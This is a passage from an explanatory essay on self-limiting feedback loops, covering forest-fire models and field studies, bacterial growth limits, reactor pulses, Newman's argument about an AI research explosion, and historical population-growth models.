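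If lightning becomes half as frequent in this model, fires become rarer and the average fire roughly doubles in size. The total number of trees burnt over the years hardly changes, because it depends on how fast the forest regrows.

Physicists also took up the model because it seemed to reach the percolation threshold on its own. A sparse forest fills in until fires can cross it, and the fires then thin it out again. If this kept the forest exactly at the threshold, fires would have no typical size. A tenfold increase in size would make fires rarer by the same factor, whether from 10 to 100 trees or from 10,000 to 100,000. Early simulations appeared to show this pattern, with a factor of about 14. The idea that a system can reach a threshold without anyone tuning it is called self-organised criticality, and it offered an explanation for similar patterns in earthquakes and real forest fires.

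The law failed on larger grids. Grassberger (2002), in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, simulated forests of up to 65,536 cells on a side, or more than four billion cells, with a θ of up to 256,000. His results agreed with the earlier ones where the two overlapped, but the supposed laws did not hold beyond that range. Earlier researchers had concluded that tree cover would level off at about 40.8 per cent as lightning became rarer, but in Grassberger's runs it rose above their predictions by up to 100 standard deviations. He conjectured that it would eventually reach the percolation threshold of 59 per cent, at values of θ far too large for any computer of the time to simulate.

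Pruessner and Jensen used grids of up to 32,000 cells on a side and also found that no single scaling law fitted all sizes. A later review, *Self-organization without conservation* (2009), concluded that the model's steady state is not critical. Palmieri and Jensen, in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited* (2017), accept this but think it may make the model more realistic, since rainfall and brain activity also seem to fluctuate around a threshold without settling on it.

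Grassberger's explanation is more useful here than the exponents. The simulated forest is a patchwork in which patches that burnt recently are far below the threshold, patches that have not burnt for a long time are far above it, and few are in between. A patch that passes the threshold keeps filling with trees until lightning strikes it. This delay in the correction causes overshoot, as in the delay equations.

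Burnt patches also protect their surroundings for a while. *Near-critical avalanches in 2D frozen percolation and forest fires* (2021), a mathematical study of related models, compares these patches to the fire lines that firefighters clear, because the patches hinder new large clusters of trees from forming. This result concerns connected fuel and does not depend on the failed scaling law.

### Where Siberian fires stopped

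Janssen and Veraverbeke studied what stops real forest fires across 5.9 million square kilometres of eastern Siberia, where more than 27,000 fires burnt about 80 million hectares between 2012 and 2022. They marked points 300 metres apart along the edges of the burnt areas, which they call fire stops, and tested what had changed at each one. They report 2.2 million stops in the abstract and 2.5 million in the results section.

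For weather, they compared the five days up to the last recorded burning with the five days after it. They counted weather as a cause only if the air or soil had become significantly damper, or the wind less favourable to the fire, and the hourly record showed a sudden change close to the day the fire stopped. For landscape, they compared trees, land cover, water, roads, slope and traces of earlier fires just inside the fire's edge with those just outside.

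The weather, the landscape or both had changed at 87 per cent of the stops. Only the weather had changed at 20 per cent, only the landscape at 28 per cent, and both at 39 per cent. The other 13 per cent remain unexplained.

| Change at the edge of the fire | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Damper air or soil | 41% |
| Wind weaker or no longer behind the front | 32% |
| Fewer trees or less plant matter | 22% |
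| Different land cover | 22% |
| Steep downhill slope | 14% |
| Earlier burn | 8% |
| Water | 7% |
| Road | 5% |

The shares add up to about 150 per cent because one stop can have several causes. Janssen and Veraverbeke counted only one of the overlapping fuel causes at each point, giving priority to the more solid barriers, so that a river would not count three times, as water, missing trees and different land cover. An old burn where the trees had not yet recovered therefore appears in the table as an earlier burn rather than as "fewer trees".

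Individual fires vary around these averages. In 2021, two fires burnt about 350 kilometres northwest of Yakutsk, with their edges only 5 kilometres apart. The Lena River and a tributary enclosed most of the southern fire. The northern fire kept spreading until August, when damper air put most of it out.

This evidence is large in scale but weaker on what caused the fires to stop. Weather in the region changes often, so some changes must have coincided with the end of a fire by chance. The sample also includes only places where fires stopped, so it cannot show how often fires met damper air or a road and kept burning. Janssen and Veraverbeke make a similar point about roads, which account for 13 per cent of stops where people start most fires and 2 per cent where lightning does. Roads are probably equally effective in both places, but the remote forests have far fewer of them.

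Earlier burns account for a larger share of stops where there are more of them. The share is 14 per cent in areas where people start most fires, and 6 per cent in areas where lightning starts most fires and burns are less frequent. In central Yakutia, less than 5 per cent of the land had burnt in the seven years before 2012, compared with more than 20 per cent in the seven years before 2022. Over the same period, the share of stops at earlier burns rose by about half a percentage point a year. This is consistent with the fuel equations, in which the loop limits itself more as it consumes more.

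Janssen and Veraverbeke cite estimates from other countries that earlier burns account for 3 to 10 per cent of fire edges in the United States and 42 to 96 per cent in Portugal. The studies use different methods, but the gap is so wide that it is unsafe to generalise from any one region. Past fires may be the main thing stopping new ones in parts of Portugal but only a minor factor in most of Siberia.

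### How long a burnt patch stops the next fire

Another approach is to look only at fires that reached an old burn. Parks, Holsinger and colleagues (2015), in *Wildland fire as a self-regulating mechanism*, mapped 1,038 fires that burned between 1972 and 2012 in four groups of protected areas in the western United States. Wherever a fire met the edge of an earlier burn, they classified that stretch of edge as having stopped the fire or not, and estimated how the chance of stopping it declined as the earlier burn aged.

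In the three northern areas, the edge of a large burn stopped more than 75 per cent of later fires for up to four years, and about half after 11 years. Parks and colleagues count a burn as an effective barrier while its chance of stopping a later fire is above 30 per cent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. By that standard the effect lasted 15 to 18 years in the north and 6 years in New Mexico. They also estimated how long it lasts in different weather, using an index of fuel dryness. In the table, moderate weather means a median day on this index, dry weather a day in the driest tenth, and extreme weather a day in the driest hundredth.

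| Protected area | Moderate weather | Dry | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Church, Idaho | 18 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| Selway-Bitterroot, Idaho and Montana | 24 years | 17 years | 13 years |
| Crown of the Continent, Montana | 24 years | 16 years | 10 years |
| Gila and Aldo Leopold, New Mexico | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |

The New Mexico forests are warm and dry, and their fires mostly run through grass and other fine fuel on the ground. One wet year can replace that fuel, whereas the northern forests need many years to build up enough young trees and branches. New Mexico therefore has a higher g in the regrowth equation of the previous section.

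Parks and colleagues measured how often a fire stopped once it had reached an old burn (75 per cent), while Janssen and Veraverbeke measured what share of all stops in Siberia were at old burns (8 per cent). Both figures can be right, because a recent burn can stop most fires that reach it and still account for few stops if most fires never reach one.

*Short-interval fires increasing in the Alaskan boreal forest as fire self-regulation decays* (Buma, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) found a similar fading effect further north. About 20 per cent of the study area in Alaska burnt between 1984 and 2016, and about 4 per cent of the burnt places burnt more than once. The study compared this reburning with a simulation in which earlier fires had no influence on later ones. Because fires were becoming more common, the proportion of burning that hit ground burnt less than ten years earlier should have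 risen by 0.52 percentage points a year by chance alone, but it rose by only 0.09. For ground burnt less than 20 years earlier, the proportion rose by 0.19 points a year, almost the same as the 0.21 expected by chance.

Buma and colleagues conclude that burnt forest strongly resists fire for a decade and loses most of that resistance in the next. The claim about the second decade is less certain, because the uncertainty around the figure of 0.19 runs from a decline of 0.16 to a rise of 0.54, and a record of just over 30 years contains few intervals of nearly 20 years. If they are right, the large areas of Alaska that burnt in 2004 and 2005 are already vulnerable again.

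### Gaps in the fuel or a change in the weather

In the basic grid model, every fire ends at a gap in the trees. In Siberia, more stops coincided with damper conditions than with any landscape feature, and a third of all stops had no detectable landscape cause. Newman's remark that a forest fire burns out because it consumes its fuel fits the grid better than Siberia, where fuel often remained when a fire went out and the fire could have spread further in a drier week.

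Part of this clash arises because trees in the basic model always ignite their neighbours, as though every day were hot and dry. Focardi and colleagues also built a version in which a burning tree ignites each neighbour only with a certain probability. They use this probability to represent tree size, but it could equally represent dampness. The forest then needs to be denser for a fire to spread. If every cell contains a tree, a fire can spread widely only when the probability is above one half, a standard result of percolation theory. Below that threshold, the fire dies out and leaves nearly all the forest standing.

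R depends on how many trees are within reach and how readily each one catches, so a low value of one can offset a high value of the other. Rain can therefore move a forest across the threshold without removing any trees. This is probably also why weather and landscape changed together at 39 per cent of the Siberian stops. A road or a thin patch of forest may stop a fire only if the wind drops as the flames arrive.

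The same dependence appears in the American data. In the Crown of the Continent, a ten-year-old burn had a 97 per cent chance of stopping a new fire in moderate weather and a 30 per cent chance in extreme weather. The burn's strength as a barrier on a given day depends on both fuel and weather, so it makes little sense to ask how much is due to each.

A simulation can isolate the effect of connected fuel, because a programmer can burn thousands of random forests under identical conditions. The 59 per cent threshold follows from the model's rules. But simulations can't show what proportion of real fires stop at gaps in the fuel, because the programmer decides whether to include weather. Field studies can estimate that proportion, but researchers can't repeat a Siberian summer without the rain to see where the fires would have spread.

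Why a fire stops also affects what one can predict. A map of connected fuel gives an upper limit on how far a fire could spread, which is useful even if few fires get that far. However, the limit is only as accurate as the map, and embers may cross gaps that look safe. If the weather ended the fire, its final size gives little information about the limit, and the remaining forest can burn as soon as it dries out.

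### Putting fires out

People have also tried to stop this loop on a very large scale. Firefighting became effective in much of the western United States in about the 1930s. Parks and colleagues explain that many forests which used to burn periodically have since become denser and more uniform. Without small fires to break it up, the fuel became continuous again.

Firefighting resembles rarer lightning in the Drossel-Schwabl model and the postponed epidemic that Kermack and McKendrick warned about. In each case, suppressing a loop while its fuel regrows can make the next outbreak larger. The comparison best fits dry forests with frequent small fires. Some forests at high elevations naturally go a long time between severe fires, so a few decades of firefighting will have changed them less. Livestock also ate much of the grass that used to carry fires, and in recent decades a warmer, drier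 climate has made the fuel easier to burn. The recent increase in burnt area is therefore not all a delayed effect of firefighting.

As more forest burns, the loss of fuel should eventually slow the increase in the area burnt each year. Statistical models of forests across the western United States estimate the size of this effect. They combine 30 climate models with the close relationship between how dry the fuel was each year from 1984 to 2020 and how much forest burnt. If the supply of fuel stayed constant, the average area burnt each year between 2021 and 2050 would be 107 per cent higher than between 1991 and 2020. Other versions of the models remove recently burnt forest from the area that can burn. The increase is then 82 to 90 per cent with a weak effect, 63 to 75 per cent with a moderate one, and 46 per cent with the strongest one modelled.

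In the weak and moderate versions, lost fuel only modestly offsets the effect of a drier climate, which is how these results are usually summarized. In the strongest version, it removes more than half of the projected increase in burnt area. The researchers chose the range of strengths from the ecological literature, and nobody knows which is right for the whole region. Burnt area still rises in every version, and the chance of a year worse than the record season of 2020 more than doubles.

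Fuel loss is too weak a limit to stop the growth, mainly because the projected fires burn too little of the forest. Even if burning did not reduce the fuel, they would burn an area equal to about 35 per cent of the forest over 30 years. Most of the forest would remain available to burn, and some of the burnt part would have regrown by the end. Growth can therefore continue for decades even when a limit is already slowing it.

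### When burning changes the plants

After a forest burns, a different kind of vegetation often grows in its place, and it may burn less easily or more easily than the original forest.

Aspen is an example of the first kind. Its leaves are moist and its branches start high above the ground, while conifers have flammable resin and plenty of fine, dry fuel. Harris, Coop and colleagues (2025), in *Aspen impedes wildfire spread in southwestern United States landscapes*, studied 314 fires between 2001 and 2020. Fires grew by an average of 1,112 hectares a day where aspen covered less than 10 per cent of the land, and by 368 where it covered more than 25 per cent. Aspen was also more common at the edges of burnt areas than inside them, which suggests that it stops some fires. The difference between aspen and conifers persisted in weather that favoured fire.

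Severe fires sometimes turn conifer forest into aspen, and Harris and colleagues think this could offset some of the increase in fire they expect from a warmer climate. This would differ from a simple loss of fuel, because an aspen forest is still full of wood. The effect could last much longer than the few years grass takes to return, but it would fade as older stands collect dead wood and conifers gradually move back in.

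Fires in the far north may also create their own barriers by thawing ice-rich ground, which can then sink and fill with water to form lakes. In the Kolyma Lowland of northeastern Siberia, where such lakes are common, water accounted for about half of all fire stops in the severe season of 2020. Janssen and Veraverbeke suggest that more fires could eventually create more lakes, leaving less room for later fires, although lakes form much more slowly than forests burn.

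Elsewhere, burning makes the next fire more likely. Frequent fires in savannas kill young trees and keep the land open for grass, which dries quickly and soon burns again. Something similar may happen in Alaska. Buma and colleagues describe a study in which a second fire replaced conifers with broadleaf trees, which burn less readily, but a third thinned out the broadleaf trees and let in grass. The change to broadleaf trees would slow later fires, but the change to grass might speed them up, so one more fire could reverse the direction of the feedback.

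Scientists disagree about how open land would affect fires in these northern regions. Janssen and Veraverbeke mention that the loss of forest to steppe in southern Siberia might limit future fires. Buma and colleagues cite hints from elsewhere that open land burns more readily because it dries faster and has more fine fuel. Both could be right, since grassland may burn often but have less fuel for each fire.

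In Brazil's Atlantic Forest, cleared land can help fire spread. Humid air and a closed canopy used to prevent most fires there. *Post-fire recovery in fire-sensitive tropical forests* (Sardinha, Giampaolo and colleagues, 2026), a study of fruit-eating birds and forest regrowth, describes how clearing has changed this. Where people have cut the forest into fragments, its edges become hotter and drier, and invasive grasses move in and serve as fuel. The cleared land, which would be a barrier in a grid simulation, is often pasture, and fires that farmers or others start on it escape into the trees. The 15 landscapes in the study each burnt between one and 11 times from 1985 to 2022.

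## Laboratory cultures and reactors that change their own conditions

Researchers can repeat experiments in a laboratory, which they can't do in field studies of fire. A microbiologist can grow the same bacteria in two flasks that differ in a single ingredient, and if growth stops in only one of them, that ingredient is the reason. Physicists can make similar comparisons with a small research reactor, which is ready for another run after about 15 minutes.

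### Bacteria in a closed flask

A bacterium grows until it splits in two, and both halves do the same, so R is 2 as long as every cell survives to divide. Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, distinguishes six phases in the life of a culture. At first the cells do not grow, because they are still adjusting to the new liquid. Growth then speeds up, continues at a constant exponential rate, slows and stops, and finally the population declines. A culture can skip some of these phases, and the slowing is often too brief to notice.

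Growth usually stops because the cells run out of food, because toxic products build up, or because the chemical balance of the liquid shifts, above all its acidity. Where food is the only limit, total growth follows a simple rule:

G = YC

G is the weight of bacteria gained, C is the amount of food at the start, and Y is the yield. In one set of measurements that Monod cites, purple bacteria gained 0.18 milligrams per millilitre on 0.5 milligrams of acetate, 0.36 on 1 milligram, 0.70 on 2 and 1.12 on 3. The yield was about 0.36 throughout.

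The straight line implies that the bacteria eat nearly all the food before they stop growing, whereas in the fire equations some fuel always remains. A burning tree can ignite another only for a limited time, but a starved cell can stay alive until it meets more food.

The speed of growth depends on food in a different way:

μ = μmax × C/(H + C)

Here μ is the growth rate, μmax is the maximum growth rate, C is the current food concentration, and H is the concentration at which the cells grow at half the maximum rate. For the gut bacterium *E. coli* feeding on glucose, Monod's fit gives a maximum of 1.35 divisions an hour and an H of about 4 milligrams per litre. Because H is so low, a culture grows at nearly its maximum rate until its food is almost gone. The table compares this formula with logistic growth for a culture that starts with 400 milligrams of glucose per litre.

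| Share of final size reached | Growth rate in the culture | Growth rate in the logistic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% of maximum | 90% of maximum |
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

Someone who only counted cells would have almost no warning that growth was about to end, as with the S-curves that Sandberg and colleagues constructed. If they also measured the sugar on the first day, they could predict the final size from the yield.

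Monod also describes a case in which a single reaction limited the growth of a whole culture. He thought this would be rare, because growth depends on hundreds of linked reactions and one alone seldom controls the overall rate. The only clear example he knew was a strain of *Bacillus subtilis* that needed the antibiotic streptomycin to grow properly. Without it, the strain kept growing for more than four hours, but linearly. Monod's explanation is that the cells had stopped making one essential enzyme. The amount of that enzyme stayed constant while everything else multiplied, until it limited the culture to a constant growth rate. Growth can therefore continue after it stops being exponential, if one necessary part no longer grows with the rest.

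### Starved, suffocated or poisoned

When a culture stops growing, a researcher can try adding food, supplying oxygen and removing waste, one at a time.

In *On Factors Limiting Bacterial Growth. I*, Hershey and Bronfenbrenner measured how much oxygen each *E. coli* cell took up in broth, because earlier data had shown that uptake rose and fell with the growth rate. In 5 millilitres of broth, oxygen limited growth even though the layer was only 2 millimetres deep and the vessel shook 78 times a minute. The cells took up more oxygen when the layer was thinner, the shaking was faster or the air was richer in oxygen.

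In 2 millilitres of broth, spread less than a millimetre deep, the cells had enough oxygen but still stopped multiplying. Cells from a stopped culture multiplied normally in fresh broth, so the problem was in the liquid. Hershey and Bronfenbrenner then filtered the cells out of a heavily aerated culture and added new ones. The new cells could not respire properly until the researchers added peptone, a protein food that was one of the broth's original ingredients, which largely restored respiration. The old waste was still in the liquid, so it could not have been the main obstacle. These tests measured oxygen uptake for less than an hour, so they give only indirect evidence about growth.

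In *Explanation for limitation of populations of Escherichia coli in broth cultures*, Freter and Ozawa (1963) added a few *E. coli* that could digest dulcitol, a sugar alcohol, to a fully grown culture that could not. The added cells did not multiply, but they grew when the researchers supplied dulcitol, even though the liquid still contained the old cells and their waste. They had failed to grow because the earlier cells had used up the food available to them.

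Waste can still matter at much higher densities. A dialysis membrane keeps bacteria in but lets small waste molecules out, and BioNumbers' *Highest cell densities by various propagation techniques of E. coli* lists a dialysis culture that reached 190 grams of dry cells per litre. The lowest entry on the list, a culture grown in an ordinary nutrient medium, reached 54 grams. The comparison is rough because the two cultures also had different foods. The physical maximum is probably about 200 grams per litre, and above 220 the culture is too thick to flow. Removing waste can therefore allow much denser growth, but only until the cells run out of room.

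The method also works on soil. *Functional regimes define soil microbiome response to environmental change* added nutrients to soil samples and found that a shortage of one of them was limiting the microbes. This was evidence against the rival explanation that viruses or larger microbes were killing them.

### Bacteria that kill themselves with acid

The soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* turns sugar into acids that it cannot survive. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew it in a liquid with 1 per cent glucose and small amounts of other nutrients, starting at a neutral pH of 7. Every hour they measured the pH of a sample and counted its living cells by growing them into colonies on a plate.

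The population grew quickly and the pH fell to about 4, a thousand times more acidic than at the start. The population then went straight from growth to decline. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells, although their count would have missed any that needed more than two days to recover.

To test whether acidity caused the deaths, Ratzke and colleagues added a phosphate buffer, which absorbs acid and slows the change in pH. They also varied the starting number of cells.

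| Buffer (millimoles per litre) | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | Died out within a day at every starting density |
| 14 | Died more slowly |
| 26 | Survived from a low starting density, died from a high one |
| 100 | Survived at every starting density |

The buffer does not feed the bacteria or add oxygen, so its effect shows that acidity killed them. At 26 millimoles, starting with more cells was a disadvantage because together they acidified the liquid sooner.

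This made the population size swing when the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day. The bacteria died out on the first day with little buffer and grew to the same density every day with plenty. With an intermediate amount, a dense population left few survivors, which made less acid the next day and recovered. The four repeats at this level differed widely, and Ratzke and colleagues doubt that the swings were a regular cycle.

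Harsher conditions could save the population. With less sugar, the bacteria grew less, hardly changed the pH and survived, while about 0.2 per cent glucose was already enough to kill them. Moderate doses of the antibiotic kanamycin, alcohol or salt also kept cultures alive that would otherwise have died out, though high doses killed them directly. All these substances slow bacterial growth, so the bacteria produced less acid.

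A shortage of sugar and an antibiotic probably save the bacteria in different ways. According to the waste equation, a population that poisons itself collapses whatever its growth rate, if nothing removes the poison. A shortage of sugar limits how much acid the cells can make, so the loop runs out of fuel before they poison themselves. An antibiotic leaves the sugar in place and may only have delayed the collapse, since Ratzke and colleagues checked the cells after 24 hours. That delay would still be enough to save a population that gets fresh liquid every day.

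Delay seems to explain much of the buffer's effect in other species too. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, a related paper by Ratzke and Gore, notes that the buffer often changes the final pH only slightly but delays the change long enough to save the population. The paper also describes *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which improves its own surroundings by making the liquid more alkaline. A population that starts too small to do this dies out. Extra buffer harms this species because more cells are then needed to change the pH.

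Another organism can act as a buffer. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a soil *Bacillus* that lowered the pH from 7.0 to 4.1 when it grew alone, and almost all of its cells died within two days. When it grew in the same liquid as a *Delftia* strain, the pH stayed near 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived. Self-poisoning in a pure culture is therefore weak evidence that a species would poison itself in soil, where it lives among other species.

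To see how common the effect is, Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 strains from a single grain of soil and picked those that changed the pH most. They report results for 21 of these. With little buffer, five died that survived with more, four grew more slowly, eleven did about equally well, and one grew better. The effect is sometimes lethal in bacteria that strongly change their surroundings, but because the strains were selected for that trait, the results don't show what share of all soil bacteria kill themselves.

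Ratzke and colleagues suggest that evolution has not removed such behaviour because a cell gains by eating sugar fast, while the whole population shares the harm from its acid. They have not tested this. Some *Burkholderia* bacteria avoid the problem by sensing how crowded they are and changing their metabolism in time, and mutants that lack the sensing system poison themselves.

### Growth with a steady inflow

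A sealed flask holds all its nutrients from the start and keeps all its waste. *Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria* (Novick and Szilard, 1950) describes an open vessel instead. Fresh liquid drips in at a constant rate, air bubbles stir the culture, and an overflow carries away liquid, waste and bacteria at the same rate. Novick and Szilard's strain could not make the amino acid tryptophan, so they kept it scarce and supplied every other nutrient in excess.

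The number of bacteria, N, then changes according to

dN/dt = (μ − D)N

where μ is the growth rate and D is the rate of washing out, meaning the flow per hour divided by the volume of the vessel. If the cells grow faster than they wash out, they become more numerous and use more tryptophan, which slows them down. If they grow too slowly, their number falls, tryptophan builds up, and they speed up again. The culture settles where μ equals D. Each cell still divides in two, but on average one of the two washes out before dividing, so R is 1.

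When the flow replaced the liquid every two hours, the cells doubled about every 83 minutes, compared with 49 minutes at their fastest. Novick and Szilard calculated that ten times as much tryptophan in the supply would raise the population from 50 million to 500 million cells per millilitre. The cells would still double every 83 minutes, because the flow rate alone determines how fast they multiply. If the flow replaced the liquid in less than 70 minutes, it would remove the bacteria faster than they could multiply, and they would disappear.

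An open system can hold a steady population for as long as the pump runs, and the amount of food arriving determines how large the population can get. In a closed system, growth has to end even if the bacteria never poison themselves. The *Paenibacillus* experiment, with its daily transfers, falls in between. The culture was closed for 24 hours at a time, which was long enough for the bacteria to harm themselves and cause wide population swings.

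### A reactor pulse

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons. R is the average number of these that split another nucleus, and it is 1 at steady power. The generation time is about 40 microseconds for most neutrons, but about 0.7 per cent emerge later, after roughly ten seconds on average. In ordinary operation, R reaches 1 only with these late neutrons, so the power changes slowly enough to control. Once R exceeds about 1.007, the neutrons released immediately can sustain growth by themselves, and the power can double within milliseconds.

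Operators of TRIGA research reactors do this on purpose, and Ravnik (2026) describes the procedure in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*. The reactor starts at about 100 watts, and compressed air shoots a control rod out of the core in a tenth of a second. The power rises exponentially and heats the fuel, which lowers R. The power peaks when R has fallen back to about 1.007, but the fuel continues to heat up, so R falls further and the pulse ends.

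Heat lowers R because the fuel contains hydrogen as well as uranium. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Hot hydrogen slows neutrons less, and hot uranium absorbs more of them without splitting. Since both elements are in the same solid, R can fall before heat reaches the surrounding water.

Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) tested an early TRIGA reactor by suddenly raising its reactivity, (R − 1)/R, by up to 1.6 percentage points. The power peaked at 250 megawatts, about 21 doublings from a start at 100 watts. With Ravnik's constants, an increase of 1.6 points would double the power roughly every 3 milliseconds and keep it above half its peak for about 16 milliseconds.

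The reaction uses hardly any of its fuel before it ends. Splitting only about a tenth of a milligram of uranium releases ten megajoules of heat, enough to bring about 30 litres of cold water to the boil. In a nuclear explosive, the reaction ends when the material flies apart, with most of it unused.

The standard model of the pulse is the waste equation, with heat as the waste and no heat leaving the fuel. This is nearly true for a few milliseconds, so the reactor can be treated as a closed system for that long. Over minutes the fuel cools, and the reactor behaves as an open system. After a small pulse, the power settles at a level where the heat just offsets the effect of withdrawing the control rod. After a large pulse, R drops below 1, and the power would return as the fuel cooled. Operators normally prevent this by reinserting control rods about five seconds after the pulse.

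This feedback is fast and reliable, but the pulse can still do damage before it ends. A larger initial excess produces a hotter pulse. Ravnik warns that if its energy exceeds the design limit, the fuel can break apart.

### Testing the cause, and escaping the limit

The power in a pulse follows the same formula that Kermack and McKendrick misleadingly fitted to the plague deaths in Bombay. But reactor operators can test the explanation by repeating the pulse with the rod pulled out further. If they raise R twice as far above 1.007, the model predicts four times the peak power and twice the heat. Ravnik compares both predictions with measured pulses and attributes the discrepancies partly to measurement error and partly to simplifications, such as assuming that a degree of warming has the same effect at every temperature.

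An intervention shows what limits growth under the conditions tested, but not necessarily under others. Oxygen limited the bacteria in broth 2 millimetres deep, while food limited them in broth less than 1 millimetre deep. Someone who had tested only one depth could easily have mistaken the limit there for a universal one.

A larger obstacle to applying these results to research is that researchers, human or artificial, can deliberately look for substitutes. A reactor cannot redesign its fuel to stay reactive when hot, and a bacterium cannot set out to invent a new food, so these experiments can't be used to estimate how far a deliberate search could move a limit.

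Bacteria can sometimes get around a shortage by switching to another food. Monod grew *E. coli* on a mixture of glucose and sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. The cells used up the glucose, paused while they made the enzymes for sorbitol, and then began a second round of exponential growth. An observer could have mistaken the pause for the end of growth. But the cells already carried the genes for digesting sorbitol, and the final size of the population still depended on how much of each food was in the flask.

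After ten days in the chemostat, or about 170 doublings, Novick and Szilard found that a mutant had replaced their original strain. The mutant grew about five times as fast as the original when tryptophan was very scarce. This hardly enlarged the population, because the old strain had already been using nearly all the tryptophan that came in. Once the mutant had taken over, it grew no faster than the old strain had, because the flow rate still determined the growth rate.

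## Historical growth curves and the argument from precedent

Unlike flasks and reactors, historical records include feedback loops whose participants looked for ways around a limit and sometimes found them, but nobody can rerun these cases as they could an experiment.

### Newman's argument

Newman opens *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* with a deliberately silly story about a small factory owner who spends his profits on research, which raises his profits and pays for more research. Within fifty years, his company makes everything on Earth and has begun expanding to other planets. Real companies also reinvest their profits, but none has grown to dominate the world in this way.

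Newman's explanation is that a dollar of research may earn back less than a dollar. He imagines a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than 16 years to recover its money. Over ten years, each dollar of research returns 60 cents, which gives the loop an R of 0.6. If the firm keeps reinvesting the returns in equally productive research, it gets back 36 cents, then 22, and so on, and the total, including the original dollar, never exceeds $2.50.

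That result depends on the size of the firm. One that spent $1 billion a year on widgets would save $30 million a year with the same process and recover its $5 million in two months. An invention costs the same whether one factory uses it or a hundred, so R rises as the firm grows, and something else must limit the largest firms. Newman says they reach the limits of their markets. Readers who replied to him cited antitrust law, which exists to break up companies that become threatening, and the inefficiency of managing ever more people. Companies are therefore a doubtful precedent for loops that stop by themselves.

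Newman's other examples are less artificial. Teachers train the next teachers, and faster chips speed up chip-design software, yet neither education nor chips have improved uncontrollably. Smartphone sales rose rapidly from 2010 until about 2015, when the market was full. Forest fires burn out, though often because the air turns damp while plenty of wood remains. Newman also observes that the Earth still exists in its current form, so no feedback loop in its history can have run completely out of control.

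He concludes that AI may well speed up AI research, but that this would not necessarily cause an explosion, because each round of improvement may be smaller than the last. He still considers it quite possible that AI will be the first feedback loop to break the pattern.

Newman made bolder predictions about the near future, and that part of the essay reflects conditions in 2023, when AI did little more in the labs than routine coding. He expected generative AI to level off well short of superhuman ability, and to advance quickly again only after someone added memory and exploration by trial and error, perhaps by abandoning language models. Developers have since added both to language models, and progress did not level off first. Most forecasters at the time also underestimated progress. The failed forecast doesn't weaken the argument about feedback loops, which never depended on a date, but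 it does show that the argument gave him little help in predicting when growth would slow.

### World population

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population, fitted to 24 estimates covering two thousand years. In their formula, the population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before Friday, 13 November 2026. Each halving of the remaining time roughly doubles the population, which becomes infinite on the date itself. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way, and the choice of Friday the thirteenth may have been a joke.

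Fruit flies in a jar compete, so crowding slows their population growth. Von Foerster thought people were different because they cooperate and invent, so a larger population could support itself better and grow faster.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into an economic model. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Using an idea does not use it up, so everyone can benefit from everyone else's inventions, and the level of technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to the population, P:

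(dA/dt)/A = gP

where g measures how inventive each person is. Suppose also that land is limited, and that people multiply until income per head has fallen back to the level at which births match deaths. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer ones, and the population grows at the rate

(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1 − a)

The constant a, which is below 1, measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. If a is two thirds, doubling the number of people raises output by about 59 per cent. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, whereas in the logistic equation it falls as the population rises.

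Kremer tested this against estimates going back a million years. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, a rule that accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The table compares this rule with the record, and the last row uses recent figures that were not available to him.

| Year | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth by the rule |
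|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 0.9% | 4.3% |

Starting from the population of 1960, the rule reaches infinity in about 63 years, close to von Foerster's date.

A match over time could be a coincidence, since technology might have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer calculated that, in that case, each doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people developed technology faster.

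The early population figures are rough, and other curves also fit the history of growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential modes, beginning with hunting. On that reading, the growth rate stayed steady for very long periods and then jumped, so the past would suggest another jump rather than continuous acceleration.

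Growth also paused several times and then resumed. Kremer's table lists 360 million people in 1200, the same number in 1300 and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The population then grew by a fifth over the next century, although someone alive in 1400 could reasonably have concluded that humanity had reached its ceiling.

The growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to Our World in Data, only three years after von Foerster's paper. However, the population did not start to fall behind his formula until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK. In the 1960s the population was larger than the formula predicted and was growing faster, so it took decades to fall below the predicted values. The gap then widened quickly. For 2024 the formula gives about 63 billion people, nearly eight times the real number.

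Rising incomes, not hunger, slowed population growth. In Kremer's fuller model, populations can grow only so fast, and technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply. Incomes then rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* gives three reasons for smaller families: parents expect their children to survive, a modern economy makes children less valuable as workers, and women gain more say. The loop changed its own environment, as *Paenibacillus* does, but it ended because the change made people better off.

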